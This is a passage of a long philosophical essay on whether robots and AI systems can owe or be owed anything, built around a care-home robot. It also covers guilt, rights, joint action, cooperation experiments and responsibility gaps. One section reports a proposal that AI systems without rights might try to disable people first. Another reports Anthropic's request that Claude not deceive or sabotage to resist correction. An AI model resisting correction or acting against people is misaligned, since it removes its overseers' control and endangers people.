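The Gradient's essay on punishing robots argues that engineers should build machines that respond to blame. Its main example is a military robot that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because a false surrender recently killed many on its own side. Any robot that works among people will meet situations nobody foresaw and make mistakes. People correct their mistakes partly because others criticise them. A useful robot should therefore have what the essay calls "machine guilt", a state, not necessarily painful, that registers that the robot did wrong and how seriously, and leads it to revise how it ranks its options.

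Punishing such a robot would mean disabling or destroying it in a way that condemned what it had done. The essay accepts that this may not strictly be punishment, since the robot suffers no serious harm. But it suggests that one reason for harming human offenders is to make them feel guilty and reform, and a robot could reform without being harmed. This argument works better for disabling than for destroying, because a destroyed robot cannot reform, although other robots might learn from its destruction.

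Some evidence suggests that people would be willing to blame robots. In an experiment published in 2012, a robot called Robovie judged a game in which participants had to find seven items. Everyone found more than seven, but Robovie insisted that they had found only five. Afterwards 65 per cent of participants held it at least partly accountable, whereas nobody held a vending machine accountable. However, the researchers were secretly controlling Robovie, although most participants thought it was operating by itself. Their willingness to blame it is therefore no evidence that a robot can answer for its actions.

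The essay's last question is why a robot should need punishment when its designers could have it revise its behaviour as soon as someone told it that it had done wrong. Correcting an agent is not the same as holding it to account, though a care home would surely prefer correction to punishment, and it would be cheaper than having an engineer retrain the robot after every mistake.

Suppose a hospital cured a nurse's lateness by operating on her brain while she slept. She would then be punctual, but nobody would have held her to account, because she had no chance to explain that the lift had jammed or that another resident was choking. A robot that engineers retrain after each complaint is in much the same position, and a spiteful complaint changes it as surely as a fair one. A care home could test a more capable robot by making some unfair complaints. If the robot defended itself against these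 and changed its behaviour after fair ones, it would do much of what we expect of an accountable nurse.

Even then, the change would mainly benefit whoever the robot visited next. The woman it left on the floor should get an explanation, and perhaps an extra visit to make up for the one she missed. Being a machine does not prevent the robot from giving her both, but it would have to do more than revise its behaviour.

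### What partners owe each other

Premise 2 also denies that a machine could be owed anything. Debate about robot rights usually concerns large matters, such as whether people may own robots or switch them off. *Robot rights in joint action* (Löhr, 2022) examines smaller claims that arise when two parties do something together. If one of two hikers gets tired and walks off without a word, the other is entitled to an explanation. If one of two people making soup ruins it with salt, the other can fairly complain. Such claims are held against a particular person, and nobody needs a court to enforce them.

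Löhr thinks the abandoned hiker would keep her claim even if she turned out to have no conscious experience, and he sees no reason to treat a robot that behaved the same way differently. Criticism, praise and apologies serve to keep cooperation going. If they do the same job between a person and a robot, he argues, people use the words correctly there too, and the entitlements the words presuppose are also real. He calls this assumption about language "not implausible" and does not claim to have proved it.

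Most robots would not qualify, because Löhr requires a robot to be able to judge whether a criticism is justified, state its own conditions for cooperating, and refuse to continue if its partner ignores them. For example, it might stop building a house with someone who kept buying the wrong wood. In 2022 he wrote that such robots might not exist yet but probably would soon.

The power to refuse is a sensible requirement but not enough. An overloaded lift refuses to move until somebody gets out, and nobody owes it anything. Löhr's robot differs because it can give reasons and listen to them. To see whether this ability gives the robot a claim of its own, we need a case in which nobody else has anything at stake.

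Suppose the resident arranges to do a jigsaw with the robot at three, changes her mind, and leaves it waiting in the day room for an hour. Nobody else needs it during that hour, and waiting is not unpleasant for it. A nurse could fairly complain, but it is hard to say what the robot has lost. Löhr could reply that the resident disregarded its will, which would be enough to wrong the robot if claims come from having a will and not from being able to fare well or badly. His argument from the function of words does not settle whether they do, because an apology might make the robot more willing to do jigsaws whether or not the resident owed it one.

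### Tasks and roles

Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, denies that existing robots are partners even in this limited sense. On his theory, two agents act jointly when each intentionally does a part to achieve a shared end and knows that the other is doing so. Two porters who lift a patient onto a bed meet this condition. A porter and a lifting robot do something that looks similar, but Miller does not think the robot has ends or intentions, so what they do is at most analogous to joint action.

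Miller is stricter still about roles in institutions. Being a nurse or a police officer involves rights and duties, many of them moral. He says existing robots cannot hold such rights and duties because they cannot recognise moral considerations or act for the sake of them. A robot could perform many of a nurse's tasks without occupying the role of a nurse. He limits this claim to existing technology and does not speculate about later robots.

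Miller's conclusion gives little independent support to premise 2, because it depends on his claim that robots are not moral agents, for which he relies partly on other philosophers. His contrast between authority and control is more useful. A manager has authority over a nurse, who can recognise that the manager is entitled to change her shift. According to Miller, people have only causal control over a robot.

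Software can obey the manager and refuse a visitor without recognising authority. A program that checks passwords will also obey a thief who has stolen the manager's password, and refuse the manager if she has forgotten it. A nurse who knew them both would obey the manager and refuse the thief. If a robot could do what the nurse does, and could also question an order that the manager had no right to give, Miller's contrast would no longer clearly exclude it.

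### Legal rights and company promises

The law can create claims even when philosophers disagree. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed that advanced AI systems with goals of their own should be able to make contracts, own property and sue those who damage their interests. Their main reason was to protect people. They argued that if such a system had no rights, people and the system would each do best by trying to disable the other first, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Enforceable contracts would let both keep gaining from trade, so each would have more to lose from a conflict.

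Under this proposal, a care home that failed to pay a robot for its work would owe it money, and a court could order the home to pay. This would be a real legal claim, like a company's claim to an unpaid bill. But whether the home had also wronged the robot would depend on what the robot was like.

Property would make it easier to hold the robot to what it owed. A court could make it compensate the resident for a missed visit, and if it needed the money for its own goals, it would lose something by paying. Under Salib and Goldstein's proposal, a machine could therefore both owe and be owed, but only if it really had goals. If a robot had no goals, the account in its name would be a fund that someone else had set aside for claims.

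A developer can also make commitments to its own system. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, its family of language models, describing the values and conduct it wants from the model. In it, the company says it cannot yet answer definitively what it and Claude owe each other. It undertakes to explain its reasoning to Claude instead of simply giving orders, seek Claude's feedback on major decisions that affect it, develop ways for Claude to register disagreement, and give Claude more autonomy as trust grows. Anthropic asks Claude to accept human oversight during the current period of AI development. Claude may object, and may decline to help with what it thinks is wrong, but it should not use deception or sabotage to resist correction.

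In the document, Anthropic compares Claude to an employee but acknowledges the comparison's limits, because Claude is not paid and cannot consent or leave as a person can. Anthropic also says that it does not treat Claude's agreement with the document as strong evidence that the document is right, since it trains Claude on the text. Hakli and Mäkelä would have a similar worry.

These commitments give people a standard for criticising Anthropic, but they do not show that the company owes Claude anything. If a man promises his late wife's roses that he will water them every day and then stops, his children may reproach him, but no one would think he had wronged the roses. Anthropic's commitments to Claude are like that promise if Claude has no interests or will that could matter morally. Anthropic treats Claude's moral status as uncertain, so it cannot be sure whether it owes Claude what it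 has promised.

### What present systems lack

Some obstacles to reciprocity, such as a lack of memory, belong only to the systems that people have built so far. A promise made at noon is of little use if the robot cannot remember it at four. A language model by itself keeps nothing from a conversation after it ends, but by 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic sold products that saved notes from earlier conversations and gave them to the model in later ones. A note would be enough to get the robot to the right room on time, just as a diary entry is for a nurse.

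Notes do not settle who made the promise. Suppose the home replaces the robot's software at two o'clock with a new model that has the old one's notes. The resident might not care, as long as something arrives at four. But if nothing does, the new model has a record of its predecessor's promise but made none itself. Companies handle this by treating a promise as binding on the company, whichever employee made it. The same rule could work for robots if people settled what counts as the same robot, though that seems to be partly something to decide, not just to discover.

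Lasting change after criticism is also limited. The language models in general use in 2025 did not normally learn from each conversation as a person does. Even if a user persuaded a model that it had been wrong, the next user would get the same model unless its developer had changed it. When users complained in April 2025 that an update had made ChatGPT flatter them, it was OpenAI rather than the model that responded, withdrawing the update within days.

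These models also had little of their own to lose, since none could own property and nobody had shown that anything was good or bad for them. The law could change to let machines own property, and engineers may build systems that remember more and keep learning. The objection from design would still apply, because it concerns how a machine began rather than what it can do. We also don't know whether any amount of engineering could make things good or bad for a machine.

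### Whether to build such machines

Even if engineers could build a machine that owes and is owed, they would still have to decide whether to do so. Bryson thinks they should not, and her argument does not depend on its being impossible. She counts an act as moral if the agent had more than one option, its society regarded one as better, and the agent could recognise which one and act on that recognition. She has no doubt that people can program or train machines to do this, but she disputes that people would gain from giving machines moral standing.

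She sees few benefits for people in creating machines to which they owed duties. It might flatter them, and in the long run it might be a simpler way to control very complex machines. But makers might disown their responsibility, and customers might spend money on a robot when their children or parents needed it. She thinks that deciding against such machines would not harm them, because nobody wrongs a robot by not building it in a form that could suffer.

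Bryson's policy requires designers to know what they are leaving out. In 2016 she could point to chess programs that beat everyone and had no wish to rule the world. Language models are a harder case, because they learn from human writing, which is full of fear and ambition, and their developers do not choose every disposition they acquire. They may well feel nothing, but their designers did not ensure this by leaving something out. She also noted the theory that the kind of intelligence people want might require pain and social striving, though she saw no evidence for it at the time.

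The philosopher Ryan Tonkens raised a related problem in 2009 for anyone hoping to build a Kantian moral agent, which would have to be both rational and free. White's *Autonomous Reboot* presents Tonkens's argument as a dilemma. If the engineers fail, they have made a tool that will always need human direction. If they succeed, they have made something with dignity, and have wronged it by making it merely as a means to their own ends. It would also deserve rights and an equal place in the moral community, which Tonkens assumes machine ethicists do not want to give it.

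The two aims also conflict in practice. Tonkens takes the goal of machine ethics to be a robot that always acts ethically because it follows its rules. A Kantian agent is free and could sometimes act wrongly, so it would not suit a care home that wants a perfectly reliable robot.

White rejects both of Tonkens's objections to successfully creating fully autonomous machines. He argues that Kant's ethics requires people to create them rather than forbidding it, and that people ought to give human rights to machines of the right kind. The supposed duty to create them is difficult to accept, since children are autonomous agents that we already know how to make, and few people think there is a duty to have as many as possible.

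Building a machine for a purpose need not wrong it. Kant forbids treating someone *merely* as a means, and parents who have a child partly in the hope of help on the farm do nothing wrong if they also care for her for her own sake and let her leave when she grows up. Engineers could likewise respect a machine they built for a purpose. But the terms on which people then keep the machine might wrong it. The care home bought its robot to work every day. If the robot could bind itself by a promise to the resident, the home would have to ask whether the robot had ever agreed to the work, and what would happen if it refused.

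## What people lose when the machine cannot reciprocate

Suppose the care home buys a robot that behaves as well as its best nurse. It comes on time unless somebody else needs it more, explains any delay truthfully and makes up for missed visits. Suppose also that premise 2 of the central argument is true of the robot, so it can't owe the residents anything or be owed anything by them. They get excellent care, and it isn't obvious that they lose anything.

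One way to find out what people lose is to compare the robot with a nurse who behaves in exactly the same way. If the residents would miss something about her, better engineering of the robot's behaviour won't supply it. But they might miss her affection and not her ability to owe them things. Comparing the robot with a dog helps separate the two, because a dog can be fond of people but can't make them a promise.

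### Stopping someone for their own good

Tsung-Hsing Ho, in *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots*, argues that an act can be easier to justify when a person does it than when a robot does. He considers robots that are moral agents only in the thin sense of Floridi and Sanders, with no feelings or consciousness. He rejects the "equivalence thesis", which holds that a human and a robot in the same circumstances have the same moral reasons for and against an act. He tests the thesis on paternalism, which means interfering with people against their will for their own good.

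Ho uses "reason" to mean a fact that counts for or against an act, whether or not the agent thinks of it. Some reasons depend on who is acting. If a seven-year-old boy is dangerously overweight, his doctor and his mother both have reason to put him on a diet, but his mother has an extra reason because he is her son. Ho thinks that every human capable of moral agency has a weaker reason of this kind towards every other human. He calls it a human-relative reason, and his argument for it starts from Strawson's reactive attitudes.

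1. People are by default participants in relationships with one another, in which each expects respect and goodwill from the rest.
2. These relationships give a person some reason to show concern for anyone in trouble, even a stranger who declines help.
3. A robot without feelings or a will is not by default a participant, so it lacks this reason.
4. So, other things being equal, a person has more reason to intervene than a robot does, and some interventions may be permissible only for a person.

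Ho illustrates the second step with Jane, who falls on the stairs and is in pain. Charlie, a stranger, sees her and walks on. He has no duty to help, since she can get up by herself, but she resents his indifference, and Ho thinks she is right to. If Charlie had stopped and Jane had waved him away, he would still have had some reason to ask again. Other reasons can outweigh this one, so it wouldn't entitle him to pull her up.

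The main example is Tom, who is seriously ill, in great pain and, after careful thought, determined to end his life. In one version, a robot stops him, in a society where robots are everywhere and stronger than people. In the other, a passer-by called Rachel tries to talk him out of it and, when that fails, stops him. Ho supposes that both interventions are justified but thinks it is less awful for Tom to be stopped by Rachel. She acts out of care for him. He may resent her for overruling him, but his resentment has a target and may relieve some of his frustration. Resenting the robot would be pointless because it has no will, good or bad.

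The two versions differ in more than who stops Tom. Rachel happens to be passing, whereas the robots are on every corner and he can't avoid them. Human guards on every corner would be awful too. Rachel also talks to him first, as a well-behaved robot would. A fair comparison would be between Rachel and a single robot that happened to pass and said the same things.

Even then, her relationship with Tom gives Rachel reasons both for and against overruling him. People expect respect from one another as well as concern, and Rachel may insult Tom by overruling a decision he has thought through. A resident with a bad hip who wants to walk to the garden alone may mind a locked door less than a nurse who stands in her way and says it is for her own good. Ho treats respect for a person's choice as a reason that applies equally to humans and robots, so he counts Rachel's concern as an extra reason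 for her to step in but doesn't count the insult as an extra reason against it.

It is also unclear where the human-relative reason comes from. Rachel might care nothing for Tom and stop him only because her employer would otherwise sack her. If the reason comes from caring about Tom, she lacks that reason, and Ho's distinction no longer separates humans from robots. Ho could reply that she has the reason but ignores it, as Charlie did. This answer is better, but it makes the reason depend on what Tom can expect of her, not on what she feels.

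This suggests what Tom would lose if the robot stopped him. If Rachel had stopped him, he could tell her a month later that she had no right to do it. She would owe him an answer, and she might come to agree with him. The robot could say the same words, but by assumption it would not owe them to him. Tom bears this loss, and improving the robot's conversation wouldn't remove it.

Ho considers several objections, including that robots may be better at the task. He accepts that this can outweigh the human-relative reason, so a robot that swims faster may be the right one to rescue a drowning child. For the care home, his conclusion is only that if a nurse and a robot are equally close and equally capable, the nurse should be the one to stop the resident at the garden door.

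Another objection is that people form relationships with robots, as they do with pets. Ho answers that dogs have feelings and can be loyal, while the robots he describes can't do either. He adds that a relationship with a robot exists only because somebody chose it, much as a parent acquires duties to a child by adopting her, whereas people have relationships with one another by default. He also says that a robot doesn't interfere with its owner against his will if he has accepted its interference. But an owner may accept interference in general and still object to a particular instance, as when a man welcomes his robot's advice but is furious when it hides his cigarettes.

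A third objection is that the robot passes on the goodwill of whoever sent it. Ho partly agrees, since he thinks people should thank or resent those who deploy a robot rather than the robot. But he imagines a father who buys the best care robot to bring up his daughter. She could reasonably conclude that he doesn't love her enough, however lovingly the robot behaves. The example is convincing because a father owes his daughter his own company. A care-home manager owes residents good care but not her own company, so she can send a robot without letting them down in that way.

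### Criticism from a machine

Ho extends the argument to blame, using T. M. Scanlon's account in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). Scanlon holds that you blame someone when you take their action to show something about them that damages your relationship with them, and you adjust the relationship accordingly. This explains why some blame is meddling. In Ho's example, Will and Lizzy are arguing in a shopping centre about whether to buy something expensive, and a stranger, Kate, tells Will to listen to his wife. Will can fairly tell Kate to mind her own business, because the quarrel doesn't affect his relationship with Kate. But if the couple are shouting, they show disregard for everyone nearby, and Kate can complain.

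A robot on an errand could also ask the people shouting to be quiet. But it isn't a person, so their shouting doesn't disrespect it, and they have no relationship with it to damage. Ho concludes that a robot that blames a human is always meddling, although other reasons may justify the blame.

"Always" seems too strong. If a visitor shouts at the resident and the robot tells him to stop, few people would call that meddling. The robot would be speaking up for her, much as a library puts up a notice requesting quiet on behalf of its readers. Ho's conclusion fits blame that a robot expresses on its own account, as if the visitor had offended it. A visitor who later felt ashamed would have nothing to make up to the robot, but he should apologise to the resident anyway. So nobody seems to lose much in this case.

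### What the robot's "sorry" can do

The larger losses come after something has gone wrong. Ho cites the film *I, Robot*, in which a robot can save only one of two people from drowning. It rescues a detective with a 45 per cent chance of survival instead of a girl with an 11 per cent chance, although he keeps telling it to save her. Ho points out that a human rescuer who ignored the detective could have apologised afterwards and said that she meant no disrespect. He might have forgiven her, which might have repaired things between them.

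An apology involves more than regret, which anyone can feel about a late train. A nurse who apologises for a missed visit also accepts that she failed to do something she owed the resident, and she leaves it to the resident to accept the apology, refuse it or ask for more.

The robot's "sorry" can still give the resident reason to respond. Díaz and Blatter's *Reasons to Respond to AI Emotional Expressions* starts from the idea that an emotional expression makes an appeal as well as conveying a feeling. A person who shows anger is telling others to back off, and one who shows guilt is asking them to forgive. Whether others should do so doesn't depend on whether the feeling is genuine. A parent shouldn't serve sweets for dinner just because a child is genuinely furious about vegetables. Anyone facing a robot that frowns before it attacks should back away, whether or not it is angry.

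Díaz and Blatter think an expression matters because of what accompanies it. If the care robot says sorry only when it could have come sooner, the resident can infer that the delay was avoidable. If it is usually more punctual afterwards, she can plan her day accordingly. If its next move depends on her reply, she has a practical reason to reply carefully. And if it might have feelings, she has reason to answer kindly as a precaution. A well-designed robot could provide most of this without owing her anything.

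To forgive someone is to give up resentment towards them for a wrong, without pretending that it wasn't one. The person forgiven doesn't have to reply, since a widow can forgive her dead husband, but they must have done something wrong. If a robot misses a visit to a resident, it hasn't wronged her unless it could owe her the visit. If it couldn't, she can get over the missed visit, as she would if a snowstorm had kept her family away, but she has nothing to forgive the robot for.

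If the delay was short, she probably only wants to get over it. That may not be enough if she lay on the floor for six hours and never walked properly again. She might want whoever left her there to understand what they had done to her, and she might want to decide for herself whether to forgive them. If the machine alone owed her the visit, she has no one to forgive.

Gratitude is different because it responds to goodwill, not obligation. A man can be grateful to a dog that lay beside him through a long illness, even though the dog owed him nothing and could not have apologised for leaving. So if the resident's gratitude to the robot is misplaced, it is because the robot doesn't care about her, not because it can't be held to account. Ho would have her thank the people who deployed it. That makes sense for the decision to buy a robot that saved her life, but she is unlikely to thank them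 each time it finds her glasses, and can just be glad to have them back.

Someone who receives a promise can also cancel it. If the resident tells the nurse to skip her four o'clock visit and sit with the man next door, the nurse no longer owes her the visit. A robot told the same thing would change its schedule, and the practical result would be the same.

People do seem able to use a machine's commitments in this practical way. *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2022) reports a prisoner's dilemma experiment in which partners could propose cooperation and commit to it before playing. When the partner, whether human or AI, made such a commitment and kept it, about 60 to 80 per cent of participants also proposed, committed to and chose cooperation. The resident could likewise plan her afternoon around the robot's "I will return at four", perhaps more safely than around a busy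 nurse's.

Promises that people make to the machine may suffer more. The resident might promise a nurse that she will do her hip exercises before the next visit, and do them partly because she doesn't want to let the nurse down. If she says the same to the robot and then watches television, she has only broken a resolution. The robot can remind her every hour, but she has to supply the motive herself. People who find it easier to keep their word to others than to themselves would lose some help.

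### Care that nobody can return

Some roboticists want social robots to return favours or ask for help, because people enjoy dealing with machines that seem to reciprocate. Nyholm (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, reports the philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe's objection that a robot cannot truly reciprocate, and that the appearance of reciprocity only serves to win acceptance, which makes the relationship deceptive. Nyholm also reports Robert and Linda Sparrow's view that a relationship is meaningful only between beings capable of affection and concern for each other.

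Van Wynsberghe draws on care ethics, a tradition in moral philosophy centred on relationships of care. On this view, a person receiving good care takes an active part in it, and giving something back restores some of the power she loses by depending on others.

She also argues that because everyone needs care at some point, a just society gives something back to carers as a group, for instance by making sure the work doesn't leave them poorer. She fears that money spent on robots won't go towards hiring and training carers, and that people who feel they owe something to a robot may do less for the humans who look after them. She would prefer engineers to build machines that help carers, such as wearable frames that take the strain when a nurse lifts a patient.

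The deception is a fault in the robot's behaviour, and designers could correct it by having the robot tell the resident that it needs nothing from her. She might still feel an urge to be kind to it, and van Wynsberghe mentions owners of robot vacuum cleaners who wanted to do something nice for the machines. But if the owners know what they own, it is hard to say that anyone has deceived them.

Having less money to spend on carers is a serious loss, but it has little to do with whether the robot can reciprocate. A robot that could reciprocate would cost the care home at least as much, and the same nurses might lose their jobs. Nurses and future residents would bear that loss, and protecting the staffing budget is the way to prevent it.

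The resident still wants to give something back. A retired teacher might help a night nurse with an essay for her nursing course. The nurse gets a better mark, and for half an hour the teacher is more than someone others look after. If the teacher offers the robot the same help, it can thank her, but her help benefits no one. This is probably the most important loss for care home residents, because many have few other chances to be useful.

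This loss doesn't depend on obligation either. A cat can't owe the teacher anything, but it is better off when she feeds it. She can't benefit the robot, because nothing is good or bad for it. If engineers built a machine that could be better or worse off but couldn't make promises, she could do it some good, but they would also have made something that could suffer.

Nyholm lists further worries about companion robots. They may crowd out human contact, which matters to old people partly because it reduces stress and helps prevent cognitive decline. John Danaher argues that people who form relationships with robots may also be less inclined to go out and act in the world, and so become passive recipients of what machines provide. Both worries depend on what the robot replaces. If the resident's daughter stops visiting on Sundays because the robot keeps her mother company, the resident loses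 those visits however well the robot behaves, but she loses nothing by the robot's company if nobody came on Sundays before.

*Are friends electric?* (Prescott and Robillard, 2020) also reports growing evidence that suggests cooperative and emotionally aligned social robots could benefit people of all ages, although the ethical controversy continues. A care home could check whether a robot displaces human contact by counting each resident's human visitors and measuring the time staff spend with her, before the robot arrives and a year later. The results might well differ between a resident with a large family and one with none.

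One of Nyholm's examples shows how easily people confuse different complaints. A care robot gives an old woman bad advice about what to wear, she falls ill, and the company uses small print to deny all blame. Better weather data would have prevented the illness but left the small print in place.

### How people treat machines that cooperate

Besides missing out on what the robot can't do for them, people may behave worse when they deal with a partner that has no claims on them. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested this in nine experiments in which 1,975 participants played games for real money against either an anonymous human or an AI. In the first experiments, the researchers told participants that the AI was being developed to reason like a human, and made its choices match those of human players.

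In the Trust game, the first player can end the game immediately, which gives both players 30 points, or hand the decision to the second player. The second player chooses between 70 points each and 100 for herself with nothing for the first player. When she decides whether to take advantage of her partner, she already knows that her partner has cooperated.

The prisoner's dilemma offers a similar temptation, but both players choose at the same time. In Chicken, a player also gains by defecting against a cooperator, but both players get nothing if both defect. Stag Hunt removes the temptation because, if her partner cooperates, a player earns 100 points by cooperating and only 50 by defecting. Defecting would also leave her partner with nothing.

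*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared their results with those of the 604 Americans who had already played. The table shows how many people cooperated and how many expected their partner to.

| Country and game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
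|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Trust (second player) | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| US, prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| US, Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| US, Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |
| Japan, Trust (second player) | 66% | 56% | 82% | 70% |
| Japan, prisoner's dilemma | 41% | 42% | 48% | 45% |

The Americans trusted the AI about as much as they trusted people, but they were much less likely to return its cooperation than a person's. This gap nearly disappeared in Stag Hunt, where beating the machine would have left them with fewer points, so they don't seem to have been trying to beat it for its own sake. The result from the Trust game is by far the strongest. The gaps in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken are statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in just the predicted direction.

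The last of the nine experiments used a new game to isolate kindness. The first player trusts the second, who then takes a risk with no chance of extra gain. The first player then chooses between sharing the winnings equally and taking everything. Of the first players who reached this choice, 43 per cent shared with a human and 22 per cent with an AI. Those who took everything from an AI felt less guilty than those who took everything from a person.

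It isn't clear that the players should have felt guilty. A program may have no stake in its score, so they may have understood their situation correctly. Karpus and colleagues allow that exploiting a machine without feelings may often be rational.

People can exploit a machine even when it acts for somebody else. In four of the 2021 experiments, half the participants learned that the AI was earning money for the institution it represented, and people still exploited it in the Trust game. In *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025), people played against an artificial agent acting on behalf of a human. In single rounds, they cooperated with it as often as with human partners, unlike the Americans in the earlier study, but in repeated games they cooperated less. They were also more likely to exploit it when they expected it to cooperate, even though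 a person stood to lose.

Something similar could happen in the care home. A resident who would never keep a nurse talking for an extra half-hour, because he can see that she is tired and has others to visit, might keep the robot that long without hesitating. The woman next door would then have to wait. She would lose out partly because the robot has no claims of its own, which makes it easy to forget that other people have claims on its time.

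A better-behaved robot could reduce this loss, but it might have to be less obliging. In an experiment with 1,152 participants, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, found that people cooperated less often with purely cooperative AI agents than with humans. People cooperated with agents designed to be fair as often as with humans, even though these agents sometimes broke their promises. A care robot that said it was needed next door and left might therefore serve the residents better than one that stayed as long as anyone wanted.

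The Japanese results suggest that exploitation isn't inevitable. Participants in Japan cooperated with the AI at roughly the same rate as with people, and they reported similar feelings after exploiting either. Karpus and colleagues conclude that algorithm exploitation is absent in Japan, which goes a little beyond the evidence. Japanese second players in the Trust game cooperated with the AI ten percentage points less often than with people, and the study was too small to rule out a modest real difference. Still, the gap among Americans was four times as large. Machines are no more able to reciprocate in Japan than in the United States, so people's habits and beliefs must account for much of how they treat machines.

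The players in these games also couldn't talk to their partners. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 126 people chatted with a GPT-5.2 chatbot before playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma with it, and cooperation was high. A care robot that talks to residents every day may be more like this chatbot than the silent AI in the 2021 games.

None of this shows that people who exploit machines go on to treat other people worse. Kant thought that cruelty to animals dulls the sympathy people need to deal with one another, and one could argue the same about exploiting machines. To test this, an experimenter could have one group play twenty rounds with a program that always forgives them and another group play with people, then give everyone a new human partner. If the first group exploited their new partners more, people who never deal with machines would also have something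 to lose.

Karpus and colleagues also warn that a company could disguise its machines as humans to get people to cooperate with them. People who could no longer tell the two apart might then start to treat real humans as they now treat machines.

### Help that creates no debts

Some people would rather have a helper they owe nothing to. A care home resident who has soiled her bed at night needs someone to wash her. However kind the nurse is, the resident knows that another person has seen her like this. She may feel that she should apologise, thank the nurse and wait before ringing again, whereas with a robot she can ring as often as she likes.

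Residents don't have to feel indebted to the robot. This is a real advantage, and it comes from the lack of reciprocity itself, because a resident could still feel indebted to a nurse who behaved exactly like the robot. A nurse can match the robot's patience and answer the same question forty times without showing irritation, but it takes effort, and a resident who notices may stop asking.

A resident's freedom from judgement depends partly on what the home does with the robot's records. If her son and the manager can read how often she rang and why, they may judge her, and she can't see their faces. The home could limit these records to what her care requires and tell her who reads them.

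A robot helper that can't think badly of a resident can't admire her either. When a physiotherapist praises her for walking to the window, she has impressed someone who knows how hard it was. When the robot praises her, she learns that she walked further than yesterday, which is useful to know, but a pedometer could have shown her that. Some residents won't mind, and those tired of other people's opinions may prefer the robot.

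So the same woman might sensibly want the robot to wash her and a nurse to visit at four. If she can choose, she keeps most of the benefits of both. If the home replaces its nurses with robots, she will no longer owe her carers anything, whether she likes it or not, and if she has no family or friends nearby, there may be nobody left for her to help.

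## Who answers for what the machine does

Even if the care robot owes the resident nothing, someone ought to answer to her for the missed visit, and it may be hard to say who. Suppose the robot adjusts its own rounds and learns over several months that she rarely needs anything at four, so it starts going first to other people who ring. One afternoon she falls at ten to four and lies on the floor until the robot arrives at five.

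A care home resident's daughter wants to know whose fault it was that a robot neglected her mother. She gets three answers, all of which may be true. The manufacturer says nobody programmed the robot to do this, because it picked up the habit in the home. The manager says the staff followed the manual. The nurse on duty reports being busy on another floor and assuming the robot had looked in.

### The responsibility gap

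In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would produce more and more cases like this. People normally decide who is responsible for a machine by asking who controlled it. The operator learns from the manual what the machine will do, and accepts responsibility for the results by using it as described. If a candle burns a house down while working normally, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

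A manufacturer cannot specify in a manual exactly what a machine will do if it keeps learning after it is sold. Matthias imagines an improved version of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, which learns that galloping saves battery power and then gallops into a small child. The parents had no reason to expect it to gallop, and the programmers never told it to. He argues that better engineering would not prevent every such accident, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

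Four claims create the difficulty, and each is plausible on its own.

1. When a machine's decision seriously harms someone, somebody should answer for it.
2. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control.
3. Nobody could foresee or control some of the decisions of a machine that learns.
4. The machine itself cannot be responsible.

If claims 2 to 4 are true, there will be responsibility gaps, cases in which nobody can fairly answer for the harm even though, by claim 1, somebody should.

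Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). If a weapon chose to bomb soldiers who had surrendered, its programmers could say they had warned the army of the risk, and its commander could say he had neither ordered nor expected the attack. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that armies should not use these weapons. Matthias, by contrast, thinks modern societies cannot do without learning machines, so they will have to find some legal and moral way of dealing with the gap.

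But people often accept that nobody is responsible for a loss. Matthias himself describes a technician who is steering a vehicle on Mars by remote control when it falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost. The daughter might accept a similar answer if lightning had cut off the home's electricity. She is less likely to accept it here, because a company and a manager chose to let a machine decide whom to visit.

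### Wanting to punish the machine

In 2016 John Danaher described a related problem, the retribution gap. People who are harmed tend to look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment, but a robot cannot deserve it, and perhaps none of the people around the robot do either. Even if an insurer paid the resident generously, her daughter might still feel that someone had got away with it.

In *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) tested whether people want to punish machines. They asked 3,315 people in the United States about a harmful act in medicine or war. The culprit was an AI program, a robot or a human, either supervised by a human or completely autonomous, depending on the group. Participants rated the culprit on a scale from 0 to 3.

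| Average rating | Human | AI program or robot |
|---|---|---|
| How responsible it was | 2.34 | 1.48 |
| How much punishment it should get | 2.41 | 1.42 |
| How aware it was of its action | 1.92 | 0.54 |

Participants thought the machines were barely aware of what they had done and doubted that punishment would work, but still wanted to punish them to some extent. On a scale from −2 to 2, their average answer was −0.75 on whether punishment would deter the machine and −0.89 on whether it would achieve retribution. They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), from which a court could take compensation, or have any physical independence (−0.55), without which criminal punishment is hard to imagine. They answered these questions before they read about the harm, so they did not invent their doubts afterwards. A smaller, demographically representative sample of 244 people gave similar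 results.

Lima and colleagues report that most participants wanted to punish the machine even though they thought punishment would neither deter nor achieve retribution, so the inconsistency is not just an effect of averaging across people with different views. Participants who expected punishment to deter machines did tend to want more of it (a correlation of 0.34), and a significant number wanted no punishment at all.

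The researchers suggest that these participants may have hoped to reform the machine, since on average they thought it could learn from its mistakes (0.55). This seems unlikely, because people who expected reform were no more in favour of punishment than others (correlation −0.02). Perhaps some of them used "punish" loosely, to mean that somebody should do something about the machine.

Participants also held manufacturers, supervisors and others connected with the machine responsible. Lima and colleagues propose testing whether people would want to punish a machine less if its manufacturer had already paid for the harm. If so, the daughter might be angry at the robot mostly because everyone else made excuses. Kraaijeveld (2020) replies differently to Danaher, arguing that people can control their desire for retribution, so the law need not satisfy it.

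### Designer, machine and user

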